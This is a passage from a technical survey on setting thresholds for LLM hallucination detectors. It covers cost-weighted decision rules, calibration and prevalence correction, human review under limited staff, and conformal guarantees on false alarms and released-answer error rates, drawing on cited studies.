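This is a standard result of decision theory. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) applies it to code written by AI, and *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses it instead of a fixed threshold of 0.5 for computer security alerts. The security framework also escalates uncertain alerts that fall just below the threshold. If the probabilities are calibrated, this is equivalent to lowering the threshold, which assumes that a miss costs more than the stated figure.

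The rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, that every miss costs the same, and that a flagged hallucination does no further harm and costs nothing to handle. The last assumption rarely holds exactly, because reviewers must also be paid to check hallucinated answers. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) uses a version in which every review costs c and every released fault costs L. Review is then worthwhile when p > c / L. If a miss costs as much as ten reviews, this version raises the threshold only from 0.091 to 0.10.

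Reviewers' mistakes change the threshold more. According to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), if a reviewed item still has a probability r of being wrong, review is worthwhile when p > r + c / L, where p is the probability of an error without review, c is the cost of a review and L is the loss from an error. If L is 50 times c, a remaining error rate of 3% raises the threshold from 0.02 to 0.05. This formula assumes the same remaining error rate for all reviewed items, including those that were already correct. If reviewers instead catch 70% of hallucinations and never spoil a correct answer, the threshold is 0.02 / 0.7, or about 0.03. In both cases, an unreliable reviewer should see fewer answers because each review prevents less loss.

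A poor reviewer can make the results worse. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studied a classifier that predicts whether a river is too warm for salmon and sends doubtful days to a simulated expert. Review improves accuracy only if the expert is right more often than the classifier on those days, which here meant more than 93% of the time. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.3% with a 90% accurate expert and rose to 93.6% with a 95% accurate one.

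Automatic corrections can fail too. In *HALMES*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) monitor a model while it describes an image and turn on a corrective method when the risk of hallucination is high. They chose thresholds that gave the highest recall within a limit on false alarms. When they raised the limit from 5% to 10% and then 15%, the share of descriptions containing a hallucination rose from 31% to 46% and then 49%. The correction can introduce errors into correct text, so a more sensitive detector made the output worse. Developers who use automatic corrections should therefore choose the threshold based on the errors left in the final answers.

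### Choosing between two rules

Suppose a system produces 10,000 answers, of which 500 (5%) contain a hallucination and 9,500 are sound. It uses the two independent detectors from the earlier example, each with a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. If both must fire to flag an answer, the system misses 180 hallucinations and raises 95 false alarms. If either is enough, it misses 20 and raises 1,805 false alarms.

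The table shows the total cost, with one false alarm as the unit.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 1 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flag nothing | 500 | 0 | 500 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Both fire | 180 | 95 | 275 | 1,895 | 9,095 |
| One detector alone | 100 | 950 | 1,050 | 1,950 | 5,950 |
| Either fires | 20 | 1,805 | 1,825 | 2,005 | 2,805 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 |

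Switching from "both" to "either" avoids 160 misses and adds 1,710 false alarms. The switch is worthwhile when one miss does more harm than 1,710 / 160, or about 10.7, false alarms.

The probability rule gives the same result. Exactly one detector fires on 1,870 answers, and 160 of these (8.6%) contain a hallucination. The only decision left is whether to flag this group. The threshold for flagging falls below 8.6% when a miss is more than 10.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

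Using one detector alone always costs more than one of the two combined rules, apart from the expense of running the second detector, because its numbers of misses and false alarms lie exactly halfway between theirs. Correlated errors shrink the saving but don't eliminate it. With a correlation of 0.5 in each class, the switch between rules still comes at 10.7, but when a miss costs 50, the cost of flagging on either detector rises from 2,805 to about 4,380.

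The detectors are not worth using at either extreme. If a miss is less than 0.3 times as bad as a false alarm, it is best to flag nothing. If a miss is more than about 385 times as bad, it is best to flag everything.

### What the usual defaults imply

Every threshold implies how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, but developers often choose a threshold without estimating how bad either is. A threshold of 0.5 on a calibrated probability implies that the two are equally bad.

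The threshold that maximizes F1 depends on the detector. F1 is twice the number of caught hallucinations divided by the sum of all hallucinations and all flags. Flagging one more answer with risk p adds, on average, 2p to the top of this fraction and 1 to the bottom. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1, so the best threshold is half the best achievable F1. A detector with a best F1 of 0.8 maximizes F1 by flagging answers with a risk above 0.4, which implies that a miss is 1.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. If its best F1 is 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.1, which implies that a miss is 9 times as harmful. The implied harm of a miss therefore grows as the detector gets worse, even though the actual harm to the patient or client is the same.

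The Youden index is recall minus the false-alarm rate. Flagging one more answer raises the index only if the answer's risk of hallucination is above the prevalence, so the threshold that maximizes the index equals the prevalence. The index gives a miss the same weight as 19 false alarms at a prevalence of 5%, 99 at 1%, and only one at 50%, a common prevalence in benchmarks.

| Default | Threshold in the example | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms | Rule it selects |
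|---|---:|---:|---|
| Fixed 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | Both fire |
| Best F1 | 0.35 | 1.9 | Both fire |
| Best Youden index | 0.05 | 19 | Either fires |

If a miss is as costly as 50 false alarms, choosing the threshold by F1 makes the total cost of errors more than three times the minimum achievable. Choosing it by the Youden index makes the total four times the minimum if a miss is only as costly as two false alarms.

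Goswami and Kurra chose their thresholds by F1, requiring a precision of at least 70%: 0.38 for summaries, 0.40 for question answering and 0.42 for dialogue. These thresholds imply that a miss is only 1.4 to 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm, which is hard to defend for medical advice.

Optimizing F1 with correct answers as the positive class has the opposite effect, because it treats false alarms as worse than misses. Bouchard and Chauhan report an ensemble F1 of 0.57 on the open factual questions of NQ-Open. With calibrated scores, the threshold that maximizes F1 would be half the F1 score, so the system would accept any answer with more than a 28.5% chance of being correct. That threshold is right only if withholding a correct answer is 2.5 times as bad as delivering a wrong one.

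Checks on the threshold often cover too narrow a range to be useful. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5 throughout and finds that moving it to 0.45 or 0.55 changes the results by at most 3.4 percentage points. If the scores are calibrated, those thresholds correspond to treating a miss as 1.2 or 0.8 times as bad as a false alarm, so the check provides no evidence about uses where a miss is ten times as bad.

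A fixed limit on false alarms also implies a cost ratio. The detector in *The Detectability Gap* (2026) operates at a false-alarm rate of up to 30% and catches 69% of hallucinations on the HotpotQA questions. If 5% of answers were hallucinations, it would raise about eight false alarms for every hallucination it caught. According to the paper, the limit needs checking against local needs and the consequences of unnecessary warnings.

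### Turning scores into usable probabilities

The cost rule needs a probability, but many detectors produce scores that only rank answers. To recalibrate a detector, a developer labels a set of answers not used in its training and fits a curve from score to observed risk. Platt scaling has only two parameters, so it works with relatively few labels. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. It can follow any non-decreasing curve, but needs more data.

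High-stakes thresholds are hard to calibrate because they lie at the low end of the risk scale. Suppose the lowest step of an isotonic curve contains 50 labelled answers, none hallucinated. The curve assigns them a risk of zero, but the true risk could be as high as 6%, three times the 2% threshold for a cost ratio of 50. Ruling out a risk above 2% takes about 150 answers with no hallucinations.

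A consistent bias in the probabilities has the same effect as using the wrong threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that expected cost rises with the size of the bias. If a detector understates every risk by five percentage points, a threshold of 0.09 flags only answers with a true risk above 0.14. The operator then acts as if a miss were about six times as bad as a false alarm, instead of ten times.

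An ensemble also has to turn several calibrated probabilities into one. In the example with two detectors, a flag from one of them alone means a risk of about 30%. If both fire, averaging gives 30% again, although the true risk is 77%. Tammet and colleagues show that for independent evidence the correct method is to multiply the odds and correct for the prevalence π, which both probabilities already include:

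combined odds = odds₁ × odds₂ × (1 − π) / π

Without the last factor, the result would be only 15%. In Tammet and colleagues' simulations, four different combining rules led to equally costly decisions at a threshold of 0.5. But when a review cost a fifth as much as a miss, a rule that didn't fit the evidence raised the avoidable cost from 0.165 to 0.182 per answer. Measuring accuracy only at 0.5 can therefore fail to reveal a bad combining rule. The formula fails if the detectors share errors. In that case, a combiner trained on labelled answers is safer.

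Telling a judge model the costs of errors and letting it decide can distort its estimates of how likely an error is. Kudum and colleagues tested this with four systems, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which estimated the probability that each of 720 code patches, half of which failed, would fail its tests. When the prompt said that accepting a bad patch cost ten times as much as rejecting a good one, and gave the matching threshold of 0.091, the estimates moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. They should not have changed, because the patches were the same. Some of the movement was ordinary variation between runs, but for three of the four systems it was clearly larger than that. Mistral's model sometimes gave the threshold as its estimate.

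The resulting decisions cost between 1.4 and 3.7 per issue, more than the cost of 1 for rejecting both patches. When the judges instead estimated risk from an equal-cost prompt and a program applied the 0.091 threshold, the cost fell to between 1.00 and 1.13. That was still no better than rejecting everything, because the judges were rarely sure enough to accept a patch. With equal costs, a version that also used a second model's score accepted 58% to 68% of patches and cost 0.69 to 0.85. Kudum and colleagues therefore recommend asking judges only for the risk and applying the costs in code.

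When a model decides without being given any costs, its threshold is hidden. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models predictions of known accuracy and asked whether to act on them or escalate to a person. GPT-5-mini escalated most cases only when accuracy fell below 53%, as if an error cost about as much as two reviews. Llama 4 Maverick did so below 92%, as if an error cost about as much as twelve. Stating the cost ratio and allowing more reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions from 65% to 87%. They also trained a small model that made almost no mistakes, but the calculation it learned can be written in one line of code.

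### Correcting for a different prevalence

A calibrated detector stops being calibrated when hallucinations become more or less common. If only the prevalence changes, from π to π′, a developer can correct each probability through its odds:

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Suppose a detector calibrated at a prevalence of 30% assigns an answer a risk of 0.50, or odds of 1, but the prevalence in use is 3%. The corrected odds are the original odds multiplied by the ratio of the prevalence odds, 1 × 0.0309 / 0.4286 = 0.072, so the corrected risk is about 0.07.

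The correction can change the decision. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for corrected scores is 0.091, and the operator should let this answer through. The equivalent threshold for uncorrected scores is 0.58. Applying 0.091 to the uncorrected scores would flag answers with a true risk as low as 0.7%, which would make sense only if a miss were about 140 times as bad as a false alarm.

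The new prevalence has to be estimated from real use. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which describes a screening step for teams of AI agents, warns that test sets with inserted errors can't provide it. If a random sample of 1,000 real answers contained 30 hallucinations, the estimated prevalence would be between about 2% and 4%, which is precise enough for most decisions.

The formula assumes that hallucinations and sound answers each get the same range of scores as before. This assumption may hold when users start asking easier questions, but it often fails when the model changes. Hu and colleagues took a detector trained on one image model and used it on a second. Its false-alarm rate was 34%, compared with 13% for a detector trained on the second model. In the reverse direction, the rates were 34% and 20%. These rates are measured only on sound text, so correcting for prevalence can't fix the increase.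 The developer has to recalibrate on labelled answers from the new model.

### Human review between two thresholds

A system can also release low-risk answers, block high-risk ones and send the rest to a person. Suppose a miss costs 50, blocking a sound answer costs 5 and a review costs 1, and that the reviewer is always right. If p is the probability that an answer is hallucinated, releasing it costs less than reviewing it when 50p < 1, so the lower threshold is 0.02. Blocking costs less than reviewing when 5(1 − p) < 1, so the upper threshold is 0.80. If a review cost more than about 4.5, no answer would be worth reviewing, and the operator should use a single threshold of 5 / 55, or 0.091.

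Yu and colleagues used thresholds of this kind. They set the cost of missing a warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. If the reviewer is always right, a day predicted to be safe needs review when the chance of error is above 0.01, but a day predicted to be warm needs review only when that chance is above 0.333. Using one limit on uncertainty for both predictions would therefore waste reviews or miss warm days.

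In the same study, an estimator that combined six signals ranked errors better than the classifier's own confidence, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. But its decisions cost more, at 0.567 a day compared with 0.416, and it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%. It had to recognize risks near 0.01 after training on only 1,195 examples. Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 other classifiers, and the combined estimator's decisions cost less for six of them. A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee lower costs, so a developer should compare detectors by the cost of their decisions.

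Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, report larger savings from combined signals. They trained a combiner to predict when a language model's content-moderation decision would be wrong, using token probabilities, stated confidence and the model's reports that the evidence or policy was unclear. They estimated the cost of a review from reviewers' pay and the cost of an error from lost customers, which made a review 0.64 times as costly as an error. For GPT-4o-mini on text, the reported cost was $127 for trusting every decision, $132 for the best single signal and $38 for the combination. Reviews fell from 331 with the single signal to 148 with the combination.

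The $38 is misleading because the study's formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, first by leaving out the error's cost and then by subtracting it. The test contained 150 wrong decisions, which implies that an error cost about 85 cents and a review about 54 cents. The published figures also imply that about 100 of the 148 reviewed decisions were wrong. Reviews and remaining errors together therefore cost about $123 for the combination and $219 for the single signal. Combining signals nearly halved the cost compared with the single signal, but saved only about 3% compared with trusting every decision.

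The cost rule predicts this small saving, because a review is worth its cost only if the chance of an error is above 64%, and about 68% of the reviewed decisions were wrong. In high-stakes use, where an error may cost as much as 50 reviews, the same combination would save far more. The benefit also varied between models. On a second dataset, of short videos, Bachar and colleagues found that for two of nine models the combination cost more than trusting every decision, even by their own formula.

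### When reviewers can't check every flag

The cost rule may require more reviews than the staff can do. The share of answers a detector sends to review is πr + (1 − π)f, where r is its recall and f is its false-alarm rate. In the example of 10,000 answers, flagging an answer when either detector fires produces 2,285 flags, which take about 190 hours to review at five minutes each. Flagging only when both fire produces 415 flags, which take about 35 hours.

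If the staff can check 1,000 answers, they should start with the 415 that both detectors flagged and spend the remaining 585 reviews on answers that only one flagged. Even if they pick those 585 at random, they will find about 370 of the 500 hallucinations, 320 in the first group and 50 in the second. They will probably find more if they use the scores to pick the riskiest ones.

More generally, Yu and colleagues prove that the cheapest policy under a limit on reviews is to start with the cases where review is expected to save the most, and to stop early if a review would cost more than it saves. Because each additional review is expected to save less than the one before it, the expected saving from the last review the staff can manage shows whether hiring another reviewer would pay. If that review costs $5 and is expected to prevent $40 of harm, the limit on staff is expensive.

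*Queue & AI* (2026) models how a backlog affects review. Time spent on one draft delays the others, so as reviewers get busier, a draft must be riskier to be worth reviewing. In the model, busier reviewers also spend less time on each draft they check, so they miss hallucinations both in the drafts they skip and in the ones they check. If a daily quota fixes the number of flags, that number stays the same when hallucinations suddenly become more common, and the extra hallucinations reach users unnoticed. An operator with a quota should therefore keep checking a small random sample of unflagged answers.

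### Different thresholds for different claims

Some false claims do far more harm than others. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* notes that an error about a polyp or the edge of a removed growth can directly affect treatment, while misnaming an anatomical landmark is less immediately dangerous. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* concludes that no single threshold is best for fields whose errors have different consequences.

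Suppose a wrong drug dose costs as much as 500 reviews and wrong clinic opening hours cost as much as five. The review thresholds are then 1 / 500 = 0.2% for the dose and 1 / 5 = 20% for the opening hours. A dose with a 0.4% risk of being wrong therefore needs review, while opening hours with a 10% risk don't. A detector that ranked claims by risk alone would still put the opening hours first.

To decide whether to review a whole answer, the system can multiply each claim's risk by the loss an error would cause and add up the results. If an answer contains both claims, its expected loss is 0.004 × 500 + 0.10 × 5 = 2.5 reviews, so it is worth spending one review on it. The sum is valid even if the errors are correlated, as long as the total harm is the sum of the separate harms. But each claim needs its own calibrated risk, because a score calibrated for single words or whole answers may be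 wrong for claims.

The system also has to identify which claims are dangerous. If it mistakes a dose for a minor detail, it applies a threshold 100 times too high. Claims of uncertain type should therefore get the stricter threshold. Most detectors cannot support a threshold as low as 0.002. Confirming that a group of doses has a risk below 0.2% would take about 1,500 labelled examples with no errors. Until a developer has that evidence, having a person check every dose is safer.

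## Thresholds with a statistical guarantee on false alarms

The cost rule needs calibrated probabilities and an estimate of harm, and an operator may have neither. The operator can instead set a limit, such as flagging at most 1% of sound answers, and choose a threshold that provably keeps false alarms within it. Conformal methods use a sample of labelled answers to find such a threshold for any score, however badly calibrated.

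### Ranking a new answer among sound ones

The developer collects n answers known to be sound and computes the detector's risk score for each. A new answer then gets a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of the n sound answers that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

The system flags the answer if its p-value is at or below the limit. Suppose the developer has 99 sound answers, and three of them score at least as high as the new one. The new answer's p-value is 4 / 100 = 4%, so the system flags it under a 5% limit but not under a 1% limit.

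The method works because a sound new answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of coming first. This requires the new answer and the calibration answers to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change any probabilities. In practice, they should come from the same model, respond to the same mix of questions and be scored by the same detector.

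With n sound answers, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (n + 1), so a 1% limit needs at least 99 sound answers. With 98, the smallest p-value is 1.01% and the system never flags anything. A 0.1% limit needs at least 999. Ties between scores, which are common with stated confidence, can also keep the smallest p-value above the limit.

Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) explain in *Beyond Validity* that the guarantee is also only an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 sound answers and a 1% limit, the threshold is the highest of the 99 scores, which may be low by chance. In 14% of such samples, the actual false-alarm rate is above 2%. With 1,000 sound answers, the rate is usually between 0.5% and 1.7%. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%, a developer needs at least 299 sound answers.

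This kind of calibration requires no examples of hallucinations, which is a big advantage where they are rare. But it doesn't guarantee any level of recall. A detector that produced random numbers would meet a 1% limit on false alarms and catch only 1% of hallucinations.

### One p-value for each detector

If four detectors each flag 1% of sound answers, flagging every answer that at least one of them flags could raise the false-alarm rate to 4%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of detectors. This keeps the combined rate within the limit however strongly the detectors depend on each other.

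Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, use ranked cut-offs instead:

1. Compute every detector's score on the sound calibration answers.
2. Give the new answer one conformal p-value per detector.
3. Sort these p-values from smallest to largest.
4. Flag the answer if, for any j, the j-th smallest p-value is at or below the j-th cut-off.

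With K detectors and a false-alarm limit of α, the cut-offs are

cut-off j = α / [(1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)] × j / K

The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K allows for any dependence between detectors, and ε is a margin for the limited size of the calibration set. If that set is large enough, the false-alarm rate is at most α with probability 1 − δ, where the developer chooses δ, a small probability of failure. This is stronger than a guarantee that the rate is at most α on average.

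The table compares the rules for four detectors and a 10% limit, ignoring ε.

| Rule | Smallest p-value | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Limit divided by four | 2.5% | – | – | – |
| Ranked, any dependence | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Ranked, without the dependence correction | 2.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 10.0% |

The last row is the Simes rule, which requires p-values that are independent or positively related in a particular way. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) compared it with the Bonferroni correction and other rules for recognizing unfamiliar images. A rule based on likelihood ratios detected more of these images than any of the others.

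Ranked cut-offs that allow any dependence are not clearly better than simple division. With four detectors, at least three p-values must be fairly low for the ranked rule to flag an answer that simple division would pass. If one detector has a p-value of 2% and the other three p-values are not low, simple division flags the answer and the ranked rule doesn't. This pattern would appear when the model confidently repeats an error that only an independent judge can catch. Simple division also needs less data, since at a 1% limit one detector can trigger a flag by itself with 399 calibration answers, compared with 833 under the ranked rule.

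A developer with labelled examples of hallucinations can avoid the correction by training an ensemble and computing one conformal p-value from its combined score. The guarantee still holds as long as no answer is used for both training and calibration.

Li and colleagues combined four consistency scores computed from the same 20 samples per question. They tested four models on CoQA (questions about a passage) and TriviaQA, and two smaller models on the math datasets SVAMP and GSM8K. The table shows recall at a 10% false-alarm rate, averaged over the models. Spectral eigenvalue measures how far the answers split into separate groups. Alpha semantic entropy is a variant of semantic entropy that groups the answers differently.

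| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | SVAMP | GSM8K |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spectral eigenvalue | 64% | 86% | 97% | 94% |
| Semantic entropy | 53% | 81% | 77% | 60% |
| Lexical similarity | 62% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Alpha semantic entropy | 66% | 85% | 60% | 40% |
| All four combined | 65% | 87% | 93% | 89% |

The combination never does badly, even where one of its inputs catches no hallucinations. It would protect a developer well if they couldn't tell in advance that lexical similarity would fail on math. But spectral eigenvalue alone does about as well on the first two sets and better on the math sets, so the combination is useful more for avoiding reliance on a detector that fails than for increasing recall.

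These experiments don't test the guarantee, because Li and colleagues adjusted the cut-offs until the false-alarm rate was 10% instead of using the formula's cut-offs. They also used 1,000 calibration questions in the main tests, fewer than their theorem requires. With 5,000, which is enough, recall rose by one to four points on CoQA and hardly changed on TriviaQA.

The labels also favor consistency detectors, because a question counted as sound only if at least 18 of the 20 sampled answers shared enough words with the reference answer. If the model delivered a correct answer but got 5 of the 20 samples wrong, flagging it counted as a success. An operator who cares about the delivered answer should expect lower recall.

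### Three different promises

A false-alarm limit is often confused with two other promises. In the first example of 1,000 answers, the detector caught 80 of 100 hallucinations and raised 90 false alarms. The same errors give three very different rates:

| Promise | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Few sound answers are flagged | 90 / 900 sound answers | 10% |
| Few flags are false | 90 / 170 flags | 53% |
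| Few released answers are wrong | 20 / 830 released answers | 2.4% |

A conformal p-value gives only the first guarantee. False discovery control aims for the second, usually through the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For a target false discovery rate q, the procedure sorts the p-values of m answers or claims, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most q × i / m, and flags the answers or claims with the i smallest p-values. With ten claims and a q of 10%, the cut-offs are 1%, 2%, 3% and so on. If the smallest p-values are 0.2%, 0.9%, 2.5% and 8%, and the rest are above 10%, the procedure flags the first three claims. Li and colleagues' rule uses similar arithmetic, but it ranks p-values from many detectors for one answer, whereas this procedure ranks p-values for many claims.

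*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) applies this procedure to AI agents that run a simulated electricity grid. One agent forecasts demand and renewable output, one estimates voltages, and a very small language model issues commands. A numerical claim counts as a hallucination if it misses the true value by more than a set tolerance. Each of the six claim types has its own calibration set.

Calibrating separately for each type of claim makes false-alarm rates much more even across types. With one shared calibration set and a 5% limit, the overall false-alarm rate was 5.0%, but the rates for individual types ranged from 0.6% to 26.0%. With separate sets, they ranged from 4.8% to 7.7%. A medical system that pooled doses with diagnoses could have the same problem, and the overall rate would not reveal it.

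When no errors had been injected into the agents' messages, the measured false-alarm rates were very close to the limits:

| Limit | Measured false-alarm rate |
|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1.17% |
| 5% | 5.07% |
| 10% | 9.96% |

The guarantee failed when another claim in the same time step was hallucinated. In those cases, GridAnchor wrongly flagged 16.7% of the sound claims, despite the 5% limit. It checks claims against each other using the laws of physics, so one false value can make sound claims look wrong. Something similar could happen in text if a detector compares the claims in an answer with each other.

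The false discovery rate also exceeded its 10% target, at 18% overall and 47% in steps with injected errors. Even when the target holds, an operator can't assume that only 10% of the flags in a given set are false alarms, because the rate is averaged over all time steps and a step with no flags counts as zero. In the steps where GridAnchor flagged something, an average of 85% of the flagged claims were sound. Without the procedure, testing each of the roughly 300 claims in a step separately at 10% gave a false discovery rate of 98%.

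False discovery control can also miss almost all hallucinations when they are rare and there are too few calibration cases. Hennhöfer and Preisach give an example with 1,000 calibration cases, 1,000 new cases and a 10% target for the false discovery rate. The smallest possible p-value is 1 / 1,001, so the procedure can flag something only if at least ten cases have p-values at or near that minimum. If the new cases include only five hallucinations, even a perfect detector would find just 3% of them on average. With ten hallucinations, it would find them all. Finding five reliably would take 1,999 calibration cases.

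### Limiting errors among released answers

The third guarantee is usually the most relevant to a patient or client, because they see only what the system releases. In selective answering, the system releases answers with low risk scores and withholds the rest. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) defines the target as the error rate among released answers.

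The usual method takes a labelled sample that includes both right and wrong answers. For each candidate threshold, a program counts the errors among the answers it would release and computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate. If 3 of 100 released answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 3%, but the 95% upper bound is 7.6%. The program then chooses the threshold that releases the most answers while keeping this bound within the limit.

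Trying many thresholds weakens the guarantee, because one of them may look safe by luck. *I-CALM* (2026) avoids this by dividing the permitted chance of failure among the thresholds, or by testing them in a fixed order. However, in *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters claims made by models that interpret images, the correction raises the limit on false claims from 10% to 17%.

Leaving out the correction is also risky. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) chose among 100 thresholds without correcting for the search. Their standard method should have exceeded its error limit in at most 5% of trials, but did so in 9% to 11%. They attribute this to the small calibration set, but the bound they used is valid at any sample size. More likely causes are the uncorrected search and random variation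 in test sets of about 586 questions.

Conformal risk control limits an average loss, so it doesn't need confidence bounds. The loss must never fall when the system releases more answers. The share of all answers that are both wrong and released meets this condition. If k of n labelled answers are wrong and released, the rule is (k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α, so a 1% limit with 999 labelled answers allows nine such errors. The limit applies to the share of all answers, not just released ones, so if the system releases only a tenth of its answers, up to 10% of those could be wrong.

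The error rate among released answers doesn't meet the condition, because releasing another answer lowers it if the answer is right and raises it if the answer is wrong. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, therefore assign each released answer a value of 1 − α if it is wrong and −α if it is right, where α is the error limit. The error rate is within the limit when these values add up to zero or less. For a 15% limit, 15 wrong answers and 85 right ones add up to zero. Lin and Dong choose the loosest threshold for which the total plus a small margin is zero or less at that threshold and at every stricter one.

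In tests with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a 15% limit on the error rate among released answers, the method released 46% of answers on CoQA, of which 14.3% were wrong. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, it released 59%, of which 13.8% were wrong. It released six to seven percentage points more than a method based on confidence bounds. But its guarantee holds only asymptotically, as the calibration set grows. An error rate of about one in seven released answers is also unsafe for a medical system.

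How much a system must withhold depends mainly on the model. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a lower bound. If a share μ of all answers is wrong and the limit is α, the system must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

A model that is wrong 24% of the time must withhold at least 15.6% of its answers to keep errors to 10% of the answers it gives, even with a perfect detector that withholds only wrong answers. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time and a 1% limit, the minimum is 4%. Real detectors also withhold some correct answers, so the actual share is higher.

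Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error limit, using six open models. At the stricter limits, the best method found a certifiable threshold in only 11% of cases. At a 10% limit, almost the only success was a data-extraction task with an error rate of about 3%. Combining scores with logistic regression raised AUROC in 23 of 34 cases, by 0.004 on average, but it never produced a certifiable threshold where none of the individual scores had. For an operator who needs a guarantee, a more accurate model is therefore likely to help more than another detector.

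### How many hallucinations a miss-rate guarantee needs

A developer can also limit misses by calibrating on known hallucinations. *The Semantic Illusion* sorts the risk scores of these hallucinations and sets the threshold near the lowest, so that few new hallucinations should fall below it. Its formula rounds up where it should round down, which matters for small samples. With 50 hallucinations and a 1% limit, it permits an average miss rate of 2%. The threshold may flag a large share of sound answers because this method doesn't limit false alarms.

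Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes more data. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses among n hallucinations would be 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 299, so showing a rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 hallucinations with none missed. With one miss it takes 473, and with two it takes 628.

To find 300 hallucinations, a developer would have to label about 6,000 randomly chosen answers if 5% contain hallucinations, or about 30,000 if 1% do. Inserting errors into correct answers takes less work, but the guarantee would then cover only the kinds of errors inserted.

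An operator can set two thresholds, one that guarantees a limit on misses and one that guarantees a limit on false alarms, and send the answers that score between them to a reviewer. For the same guarantees, a better detector leaves fewer answers to review.

### What breaks a guarantee

All these guarantees assume that the calibration answers resemble the answers in use. A new model can break this assumption even if the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight models with a method that returns a set of possible answers and should include the right one 90% of the time. On the hardest dataset, the sets included the right answer 90.2% of the time when the same model supplied the calibration data, but only 63.9% on average when a different model did, and 50.8% with the worst choice of calibration model in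 each case. An upgrade within one model family may cause a smaller drop, but an operator should still recalibrate after every upgrade.

New kinds of question have a similar effect. In 16 tests, Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, and the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 14. These tests were severe, since the models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new questions. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) also found frequent failures when the calibration data came from a different source. Scores based on entailment seemed robust to the change with one scoring model but not with another, so passing one such test doesn't show that a type of detector is robust.

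Wrong labels can make the system miss hallucinations or look safer than it is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 calibration answers labelled sound are really hallucinations, and the detector gives them the 20 highest scores. Under a 1% false-alarm limit, a new answer is flagged only if it outscores all but at most nine of the 1,000. The limit still holds, but the system catches only about half of similar hallucinations, even though the detector separates the two classes perfectly. When the guarantee instead limits the error rate among released answers, and labellers miss 30% of the errors, a certified rate of 1% may really be about 1.4%.

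A guarantee for all answers together can also allow a high error rate in a small group. When Salem and colleagues changed the mix of easy and hard questions, the standard method exceeded its 10% error limit in up to 47% of trials. Their alternative, which sets a separate threshold for each group, stayed within the limit in all 500 trials for two of three models. But with this method, one of those two models, Qwen3-4B, answered only 48% of the questions, down from 85%. Its error rate was 1.8%, far below the limit, so the method withheld many more answers than necessary.

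Small groups are hard to certify because each needs its own data. To certify five groups at once with 95% confidence, a developer can allow each a 1% chance of being certified wrongly. Certifying that a group's error rate is below 1% then requires 459 released answers from that group with no errors. If questions about children make up 2% of a hospital's total, a random sample would need about 23,000 released answers to include 459 about children, so sampling those questions separately is far more practical.

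Continuous monitoring can detect some of these failures. Kotte tested a monitor that releases an answer only while the accumulated evidence shows that the error rate is within the limit. The error rate stayed within the limit in all 16 tests with changed datasets. On easier data, where the limit was achievable, the monitor released 65% to 97% of answers. However, it needs feedback on whether each answer was right, including the ones it withheld. Kotte proves that a method with feedback only on released answers cannot guarantee the limit under arbitrary changes unless it releases nothing.

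## Operating points in medicine, law and other high-stakes uses

To set a threshold for a particular use, an operator needs to know how serious each kind of error is and have labelled answers like the ones users will see. There is some evidence on both in medicine and law, but few studies in either field report recall and the false-alarm rate at a stated threshold. Even fewer show what a doctor or lawyer did after a detector flagged an answer.

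### Medical images

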